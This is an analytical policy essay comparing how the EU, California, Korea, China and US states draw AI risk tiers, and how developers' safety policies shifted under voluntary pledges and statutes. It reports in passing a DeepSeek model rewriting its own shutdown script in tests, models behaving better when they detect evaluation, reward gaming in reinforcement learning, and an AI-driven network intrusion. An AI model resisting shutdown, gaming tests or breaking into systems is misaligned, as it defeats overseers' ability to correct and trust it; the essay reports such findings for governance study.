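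So far the administration has mainly put pressure on a law covering everyday harms, Colorado's 2024 Act. The Justice Department and xAI sued over it, and the state replaced it before any court ruled. Legislators had already spent two years delaying the law and trying to amend it, though the suits may have hurried them. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's (Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)). Butler's group replied that the commission has no such authority.

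Only Congress could settle the matter quickly, and its main bill, the FRONTIER Act, is moving closer to the states' position, since Representative Trahan now wants to override only the weaker state laws. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called for a single national approach at a debate on 1 December and warned that conflicting state rules would cost small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, proposed that the federal government handle catastrophes that cross state lines and that states keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He rejected even a three-year freeze on state laws, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

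The state laws already allow federal rules to replace some of their requirements. California and New York can accept incident reports that a company makes under a federal law or guidance document at least roughly as strict as their own rules. A company that chooses this option and then fails to meet the federal requirements violates state law. Illinois will accept federal reports only if the federal rules also require equivalent audits. No federal statute qualifies yet, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect two days before the new Congress opens.

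## How the risk tiers are drawn, compared on three example systems

An AI system can face the strictest duties in one country and none in another, even when both governments fear the same harm. Three invented systems make the differences easier to see:

- a hacking model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and is very good at exploiting software flaws. Its developer earns $200 million a year and lets anyone download it.
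- a hiring tool that ranks job applicants and runs on a small model
- a companion chatbot with 20 million users.

We assume all three systems are available in China, the European Union, South Korea and California. The catastrophic-risk laws in New York and Illinois would give the same results as California's SB 53.

| | China | European Union | South Korea | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking model | No fixed tier; skill at hacking raises its grade, which is advice | Presumed systemic risk: over 10^25 | Outside both sets of duties: under 10^26 and not tied to a listed field | Outside SB 53: under 10^26 |
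| Hiring tool | Graded mainly by its use and reach, again as advice | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 | High-impact on paper; probably outside if a recruiter takes part | Outside SB 53; discrimination law applies |
| Companion chatbot | Binding rules for companion services; no AI partners for minors | Must tell users it is AI | Must tell users it is AI and label its output | Binding rules for companion chatbots |

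### Four results for the hacking model

Training the model took three times as much computation as the EU's threshold, and on that basis alone the law presumes that it poses systemic risk. Its developer therefore takes on every duty in that tier, even though it gives the model away. The developer could also be fined a larger share of its revenue than a giant company could. Since 3% of its yearly revenue is only $6 million, the €15 million limit applies instead, which is more than 7% of that revenue.

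California's law excludes the model because of its training compute, before its hacking ability is considered. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the developer's revenue matters only if its model exceeds that threshold. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments narrowed the bill by raising the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removing foundation models below the compute threshold. This developer's $200 million in revenue would have exceeded the earlier revenue threshold, but SB 53 now places no requirements on it. Even the clause that encourages voluntary incident reports on smaller models applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on how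 to implement SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) count the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

Korea's threshold for high-performance AI is also 10^26, so the model falls below it too. If a water company later used the model to run a treatment plant, the high-impact duties could apply to that use, but they would not address a criminal who had downloaded the same model.

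Chinese officials would have to weigh setting, intelligence and scale. The system's hacking skill should raise the grade, but they could only guess at its setting and scale. One careful official could reasonably choose "considerable" and another "major". China Briefing reports that TC260 published a draft national standard on classifying and grading the security of AI applications in July 2026, so a formal method may follow.

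### The hiring tool and the chatbot

The size of the model behind the hiring tool has almost no effect on the tool's risk tier in any of the four places. The EU's AI Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, and a tool that profiles applicants cannot claim the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk. The vendor will have to look for biases and correct them, but only from December 2027. In Korea, the tool should count as high-impact because it is in a listed field and affects people's chances of getting a job. But the ministry has said it would count only systems with no person involved in the decision, which could exclude the tool.

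SB 53 doesn't cover biased hiring, which California handles through discrimination law and measures on AI at work. The governor's office lists workers among the subjects of its AI laws, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). China's framework lists discrimination as a risk, so the vendor gets advice and a grade, but any penalty would have to come from another law.

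China and California have the strictest rules for the companion chatbot, and each sets them in a separate law on that kind of product. In the EU, the tier depends on the chatbot's design. A chatbot that only exchanges text is in the transparency tier and must tell users that it is a machine. One that also infers users' emotions from their voices is in the high-risk tier, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition covers emotions inferred from biometric data but not from typed words. A chatbot that exploits a child's age to distort the child's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm is illegal.

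The 20 million users have surprisingly little effect on the duties that apply in Europe. The AI Act bases its presumption about a model's reach on registered business users, not private ones. The Digital Services Act's heaviest duties begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU and apply to platforms and search engines. The Commission may consider the number of private users when it decides whether to designate a general-purpose model, but it doesn't have to act on that number. In Korea, companionship is not one of the ten fields. A product that millions of people confide in is therefore subject to roughly the same duties in Korea, and by default in the EU, as an airline's booking assistant.

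### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Two months later, European negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 for the AI Act. Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4, then the best-known leading model, was trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would put it above the European threshold. No model known at the time exceeded the general American threshold, so reporting under it would begin with the next generation.

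California legislators set the threshold at 10^26 training operations in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and again in SB 53. New York, Illinois, South Korea and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act chose the same threshold. Tests had not shown that models become dangerous at that point.

Compute appealed to lawmakers because developers can estimate it in advance and because large training runs are hard to hide. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 90 days it completes about 3 × 10^21, so a run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 chips for that long. The hacking model would need nearly 10,000. Either run would produce chip orders, electricity bills and data-centre contracts that an inspector could check.

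At a rent of $2 per chip per hour, a 10^26 run costs about $140 million and the hacking model about $40 million. A start-up with rich investors could afford the second, which would fall below a 10^26 threshold. In October 2026, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected to a draft federal bill with a lower threshold of 10^25. He attributed the draft to Anthropic and predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is probably right that the number of companies above the threshold would grow, but if start-ups can afford to train a model that hacks well, that is also a reason to include them.

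### What Anthropic's figures mean for each threshold

Companies mostly keep their training compute secret from competitors, so for years outsiders could only guess which models were above the threshold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article.

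Counting later training doesn't change this. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that the company's figure also includes those stages. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers only "most" models, and guessed that the largest, Mythos and Fable, are above the line.

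If Nesov is right, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 and must publish a safety policy. But the policy, the reports on new releases and the duty to report incidents apply only to its frontier models, so most of the year's Claude models would be outside all three requirements. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway, but a less careful company with equally efficient methods could release a similar model with no obligations under SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws have the same weakness. The figures also make it easier to believe the Korean ministry's statement that practically no model met its threshold.

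The European threshold probably covers more of these models. ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that American lawmakers lower their threshold to 10^25, and that McCandlish expects this to cover more Claude models. At least some must therefore lie between the two thresholds. McCandlish has not disclosed whether any are below 10^25, where the Commission would have to designate them one by one.

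McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face intrusion outside the rules, but that is at best part of the explanation. Most of SB 53's categories of reportable incident require actual harm, so the intrusion probably would not have been reportable even if OpenAI's models were well above the threshold. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the intrusion was reportable in Europe but that future ones may not be.

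#### Counting the operations

The rules on later training matter most when a company keeps improving one model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then adds 1.2 × 10^25 in each of three updates. The total is 9.4 × 10^25 after the second update and 1.06 × 10^26 after the third, so the developer takes on new duties with a release that may be minor.

SB 53 has a gap when two companies share the training. One firm could train an open-weight model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and another could train it further with 5 × 10^25. The finished model would have taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold. But the statute defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold, so neither firm would qualify. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes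 responsible as its developer if it uses more than a third of the original compute, so the second firm would have duties in Europe.

The two laws also differ on which compute they count. A recital in the AI Act includes the compute a developer spends on generating synthetic training data, while SB 53 mentions only the original training run and later changes to the model. A developer that used a large model to generate training data for a smaller one might therefore have a higher total under the AI Act than under SB 53.

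#### How fast a fixed number ages

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many tests on one scale to compare models of different ages, and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds equals about 15 months of algorithmic progress.

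At a rate of sixfold a year, efficiency has improved about eightfold in the little over 14 months since Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The hacking model's 3 × 10^25 operations are therefore equivalent to about 2.5 × 10^26 at September 2025 efficiency, which is well above the statute's threshold, but under the statute the model still counts as a third of the necessary size.

The estimate is an average and may not fit smaller training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. So it would be wrong to conclude that a hobbyist can now match the best models of 2024. This caution matters less for the hacking model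 because it is large.

Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, and California's required annual reviews may lead them to do so. But lowering it would cover more companies whose models are ordinary by current standards, which is Sacks's complaint, while leaving it unchanged would exempt more capable models. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run.

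### Measuring ability instead

Measuring ability directly would solve the problem if anyone could do it reliably. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies limit themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

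Kaplan replied by comparing models' loss with their ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137, while o3, at 0.902, scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, because loss does not reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning, a stage that total compute at least includes. Kaplan also warned that developers facing a limit on loss might rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to raise its score by improper means.

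Legislators could instead set the boundary by testing for the dangerous ability itself, as companies do in their own policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how such a test can work for biological weapons. Researchers ask novices to carry out a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. This gauges the danger much more directly than a count of operations does, but it is slow and expensive, and the developer has to finish most of the training first.

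The results can be hard to interpret too. Anthropic's scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, have fallen as its models have grown, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the larger models are also more aware of being tested, so part of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they know they are being tested. METR warns that abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

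Social scientists often use things they can observe to measure something they can't, such as a prisoner's risk of reoffending. They ask whether the measure captures what it should and whether different assessors would get the same result. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) applied this approach to version 1.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels, and identified six problems.

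The policy's definition of a catastrophe had two problems. It considered one model at a time, although an attacker could combine the hacking model with another that writes convincing emails, neither of which is dangerous enough alone. It also covered only devastation "directly caused" by a model, which left out disasters with several causes. California's SB 53 avoids part of the second problem because a model only has to contribute materially to the harm. But every compute threshold still applies to a single model.

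Kasirzadeh also criticised the levels for having open-ended descriptions and numbers that Anthropic had not rigorously justified. The assessments relied on red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and their failure to provoke it doesn't prove that nobody else could. Nothing held a developer to account if it rated a dangerous model as safe. Illinois's audits will help with this last problem only when a company has broken its own rules.

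Companies have tried to leave a margin for error. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches one of its critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added "tracked" levels in some areas. A legislator could do the same by requiring testing at a low threshold and imposing restrictions at a higher one.

### Sorting by use, reach or several factors

Each alternative to sorting by compute or ability misses one of the three systems. Sorting only by use would catch the hiring tool but miss the hacking model, whose developer could truthfully describe it as software for finding bugs. Sorting by the number of users would catch the chatbot but miss a five-person group's dangerous model if it had no customers. SB 53 combines compute with revenue to spare small firms, which makes this gap worse because a model must pass the compute test before its developer's revenue matters.

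Weighing several factors together, as the Chinese framework does, could cover all three systems. But the hacking model's developer couldn't know its grade in advance, and an official who wanted to favour a leading domestic company could use the factors to justify doing so. Korea's rule for high-performance AI leaves similar room for judgement on models above 10^26.

The EU's rebuttable presumption is a reasonable compromise. A company can roughly predict how its model will be classified, and officials can still act if a smaller model turns out to be good at hacking. But this works only if the Commission has enough staff to notice such a model before its developer publishes the weights, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

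### How to justify a boundary for catastrophe

Whichever measure a government picks, someone has to explain why the boundary is where it is. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must set measurable thresholds for each systemic risk and justify them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that clear tiers also help the public discuss how much risk to accept. It advises risk managers to consider a model's benefits once they understand its potential harms.

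Definitions of a catastrophe differ widely in scale. SB 53 sets the figure at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while Anthropic's first policy referred to thousands of deaths. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a definition that gives several million deaths as an example.

Chin's method could still supply the missing justification. It traces a risk from a hazard, such as a model with biological skills, through an event, such as the release of a pathogen, to the resulting deaths. Chin doesn't set tiers, but a regulator could assign a probability to each step and work backwards to a boundary between tiers.

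In an example with invented numbers, ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon. One in ten can obtain the materials, and one in ten of those that succeed in the laboratory can release the result effectively. The expected number of attacks a year is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1, multiplied by the share of groups that succeed in the laboratory. If the government will tolerate no more than one attack in 200 years, or 0.005 a year, that share must not exceed 5%. Researchers can estimate that share with the kind of trial the Frontier Model Forum describes. A model that enables more than 5% of novices to complete the laboratory work belongs in the higher tier.

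This is a better argument than "10^26 was above every model in 2023", because a critic can see and dispute each assumption. But the limit depends heavily on how many groups are assumed to try each year. If 100 try, it drops from 5% to 0.5%. Small percentages also require large trials. Researchers would need nearly 600 people in each group to distinguish a 5% success rate from a 2% one by the usual statistical standards, and they would have to repeat the trial for every important model.

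The method suits biological attacks because the steps follow one another. For risks in which small failures interact and reinforce each other, Chin recommends different techniques, such as analysing a whole system for weak controls. Gradual loss of control, one of the six risks Chin examines, has no laboratory step whose success rate could be measured. A legislator who wanted a tier for it would need another indicator, such as the amount of compute a company uses to automate its own AI research. California's expert panel recommended in November that developers disclose this amount, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, but legislators have not yet made the recommendation law.

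## Guidance and statute compared: what developers did under each

A threshold makes a difference only if companies behave differently once they cross it. Nobody has tested this properly, because no government has issued guidance to one group of AI developers and imposed a binding law on a similar group. Researchers have instead counted the policies companies publish, scored the commitments in them, and followed a few cases in which a company's own rules were an obstacle to a release.

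### A promise with a deadline

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety policy on severe risks before the next summit, in France the following February (ETO AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Four more companies joined later. Signatories also promised, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. The promise to publish is easy to check because it came with a list of companies and a date.

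The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, checked the original sixteen companies after the deadline. Six had met the commitments in full, four in part and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. The Midas Project (2025) named Meta, Mistral AI and xAI among the companies that missed at least one part.

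METR asked the simpler question of whether a company had published any such policy. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed seven of the twenty signatories with nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's document covered AI on devices, which left eleven signatories with a policy. By December, Nvidia had also published one, and METR still listed six with nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a policy.

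The promise probably led some companies to publish safety policies. METR's first comparison of these policies, in August 2024, covered three companies, and its list had grown to eleven by March 2025. Some of the eight added might have published anyway. Over the next nine months, with the deadline past and no penalty for missing it, only one more company published a policy.

### How much the policies promise

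Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve published policies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave the passage that justified each mark. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The study also calculates the score an imaginary company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. That company would score 54%, three times the median, by doing only things that at least one AI company had already promised to do. This partly addresses the concern that it may be unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power.

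| Area | Best existing practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, which requires no new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Many policies also used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in their passages on pausing development, so an outsider could hardly show that a company had broken its commitments.

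Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter enforcement of the EU's AI Act, and they concede that scoring involves judgement. They also scored documents rather than conduct, so a company's score may not reflect how carefully it tests its models.

Cohere's low score of 8% comes from a study that looked for plans to deal with catastrophes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that Cohere's policy mainly covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination, so the score is weak evidence of how well Cohere handles those everyday harms. Most of the other policies cover only extreme risks, although Nvidia's lists unlawful discrimination "at-scale" alongside cyberattacks.

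### Anthropic withdraws a pledge

Two months after the study came out, Anthropic replaced the policy that had ranked first. The company had published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other developer had such a policy. The policy tied each safety level to a set of safeguards, and Anthropic would hold back any model that reached a level before the safeguards were ready.

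Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped both the levels and the commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic now has to make a "strong argument" that a model is safe enough, publish a risk report every three to six months, and keep a public list of safety goals, which it can change. The policy still covers models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, but no longer covers nuclear weapons or hacking. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic dropped hacking because its models would now pass every hacking test.

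Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, which could result in "a world that is less safe". It still promises to delay a dangerous model if it is ahead of its rivals, and to try to match any rival's strong safeguards.

Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on in making important decisions. He thinks the old levels were useful because they constrained the company, whereas a company can always persuade itself with its own argument if a release matters enough. He calls the new document a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

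Anthropic's point about rivals is serious, but the company knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and the pledge was always going to hurt it once it applied. Its reasoning is a good argument for a statute, because a pause would put the company at much less of a disadvantage if the law made its competitors pause too. Version 3.0 partly reflects this by separating what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do.

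Anthropic also revised the policy again after the rewrite. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and five between February 2026 and the current version 3.4, so a reader has to check the date to know what Anthropic has promised.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek moved in the opposite direction. When the Chinese company released its V3.2 model in December 2025, it published no evidence that it had tested the model's safety before release, according to *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. Such omissions were common in China, where only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading developers came with published safety results, according to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported by the Bulgarian news site Actualno. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy on "systemic risk",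 though China has no statute on extreme risk and DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments.

DeepSeek's policy is mainly about open-weight releases. The company will compare each new model with the strongest publicly downloadable model and with the leading closed models. It makes these comparisons separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026).

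| Level | How the model compares in a risk area | Can DeepSeek publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best downloadable model | Yes, under standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the best downloadable model, but behind the leading closed ones | Only after it analyses and reduces the risks and its ethics committee approves |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Only if it also documents a sufficient margin of safety |

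Suppose the best downloadable model solves 40 of 100 hacking exercises and the best closed model solves 80. A DeepSeek model that solves 35 would be in L1, one that solves 60 would be in L2, and one that solves 85 would be in L3. DeepSeek's method relies on expert judgement rather than numbers like these.

If a rival then publishes a model that solves 70, the DeepSeek model that solves 60 drops to L1, although it is as dangerous as before. There is a case for this, since a criminal would download the rival's model instead. But if every developer reasoned this way, each careless release would lower the standard for the rest. Stelling and colleagues raised the same worry about American companies that measure risk relative to competitors.

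DeepSeek will also test open-weight candidates without the filters that protect its online service, because downloaded weights don't include them. In an outside test by Concordia AI, published about a week before the policy, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company has separated the staff who test models from those who release them, and in future model documentation it must state which risks it assessed and why it published the model. It does not promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses, so outsiders could not check the most important decision. The policy applies to future models, so it has no track record yet.

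DeepSeek was under some outside pressure when it wrote this. Observers had speculated since early 2025 that Beijing would force Chinese developers to stop publishing weights, as Webster (2026) recounts in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* In September, TC260 had issued version 3.0 of its framework, which warns about models that evade control. The policy also seems to draw on European rules. It uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk", and its four areas nearly match the four compulsory risks in the EU's code of practice, which DeepSeek has not signed. DeepSeek may have been preparing for European regulators, although it is not known to have published anything saying so.

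### What companies did once the law applied

The EU's duties on systemic-risk models began in August 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Both require developers to write safety policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published longer policies, either new or updated, as the American and European deadlines approached. It also found that the policies had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

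Reviewers for the same index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at a set level of danger over the same period, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In December 2025, METR had still counted eight policies with conditions for halting development.

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public documents. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute has campaigned for years for drastic action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its views, so the grades may be harsh. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safeguards. These objections matter less for the finding on pauses, because anyone can check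 it by comparing a policy's old and new text.

Some companies now keep their voluntary safety policy separate from the document they publish to comply with the law. TensorFeed, a website, reports that Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with a "Frontier Governance Framework" separate from its existing policy. Suppose a company promises a pause at some level of danger in its voluntary document, but only a review by senior staff in its legal one. The company could hold the review, skip the pause and still argue that it had complied with the law. Keeping the documents separate is sensible legal advice, but it leaves the stricter promise in the document that is harder to enforce.

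In two disputes in February 2026, developers also decided for themselves what their safety policies required. Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy calls for new risk tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* asked whether the company had published any, and a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. In OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project, Fortune (2026) notes that the company had explained its reading of its own rule in the safety report it released with the model. Both companies may have been right about the risk, but no outside body could settle the question before the models were released.

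As far as the public record shows, officials have not yet used the main penalties in either law. California's case against OpenAI relies on older laws. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, has called it a mistake that the law did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

California's leaders concluded within a year that disclosure was not enough. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Governor Newsom asked state agencies for proposals on outside testing, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. The proposals came on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News, they would have the state, rather than each company, set the minimum standard, and the state could also cap the use of AI to design its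 own successors. Newsom had also recently signed two bills that should make outside checks easier. SB 813 sets up a system of independent bodies to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with rules on their independence.

### Several pressures at once

This evidence doesn't show that the law caused the fuller policies, or that it failed to make them stricter. When OpenAI published its new document in May 2026, SB 53 was already in force, the European Commission's enforcement powers were three months away, New York's law was coming, and customers and reviewers were asking questions. Any of these could explain the document. Comparing countries doesn't help much to separate these causes, because a developer that sells one model everywhere may follow the strictest rule everywhere.

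The laws also resemble what companies were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the American think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that resembled industry practice had become law. If legislators require what the leading companies already do, those companies can comply without changing much. The laws should affect companies that did less more strongly, but there is little evidence about those companies.

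It is unclear why the pause commitments weakened while the laws were taking effect. Anthropic cited competition. The laws may have contributed by giving companies a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz wonders whether Anthropic now calls its plans "goals" to avoid violating SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but this is a guess, and Anthropic's separate compliance document would already have given it much of that protection.

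Some developers' policies are also less visible to outsiders than others'. Mistral, for example, signed the EU's code, so it may have given the AI Office a policy that METR could not count. Harm would be a better measure than the number of policies, but few governments collect the data. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a review of 24 countries by the China-based World Internet Conference, found that fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

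Illinois will require audits from 2028 and New York will not, which may allow a better comparison, although the same developers sell in both states. Comparing developers just above and just below 10^26 operations would be more informative if they could be identified. The evidence so far shows only that eight of twenty companies failed to keep a simple promise to publish when nobody could punish them, and that legal deadlines coincided with longer policies but not with firmer limits.

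### How guidance gains force without a vote

Guidance can have legal or commercial consequences even if no legislature makes it compulsory. Most simply, a government can refuse to buy from companies that ignore it. The United States already does something similar with cloud computing, where a provider needs security authorisation under the FedRAMP programme before agencies can use its service. But a developer that doesn't want government customers can ignore such a condition.

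Courts provide another route. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and published guidance can help the court decide what reasonable care is. Suppose a developer gives an agent far more access than its task needs, and the agent breaks into a hospital's network. The hospital's lawyers could point out that federal agencies had advised against this in October 2026. The guidance would not decide the case, since the developer could argue that its own precautions were as good, but the developer would have trouble claiming that nobody could have foreseen the problem. Foreseeability already matters in California's suit, where the attorney general calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The federal practices came out three months after that attack, so they will matter more in later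 cases.

Texas gives a legal defence to companies that follow guidance. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework. Colorado's abandoned 2024 act contained a similar defence. The Texas law refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile. If NIST removes advice on discrimination, as the White House has asked, the defence will depend on a version without that advice, although no Texan legislator has voted on the change. The defence applies only to the Texas act, so it would not stop the hospital from suing.

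Consumer law can make a voluntary promise enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in any industry. In October 2026 it confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could impose significant costs and change how it designs its models, so an investigation can influence a company before any finding against it.

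The commission has not said publicly which promises, if any, it thinks the companies broke. But under the same principle, a developer that tells customers outside experts test every model, and then skips the test, may have deceived them even though no law required the test. Consumer law is less useful against a company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did, because the company has misled nobody about the new policy. Like SB 53, consumer law therefore encourages companies to be honest about their safety policies rather than to make them strict.

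### RAND's four compliance models

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare four ways to get developers to protect their systems. They studied seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed officials, companies and security experts. The report covers security, such as preventing model theft, rather than AI harms in general.

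| Model | What happens to a company that falls short | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards, set by a new law | Penalties or a suspension of operations | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Loss of government business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Loss of the certificate, with public notice | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
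| Self-regulation with government help | Nothing | Low | Low | Light |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements of AI companies, but their case studies provide a useful test for the laws now in force. In those studies, regimes worked badly when they lacked any of four elements: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. SB 53 has enforcement, but each company writes most of its own requirements and nobody has to verify that it follows them. Illinois will add verification in 2028. The EU has all four elements on paper, although its AI Office is short of staff. Britain's security code sets requirements but has little of the other three elements.

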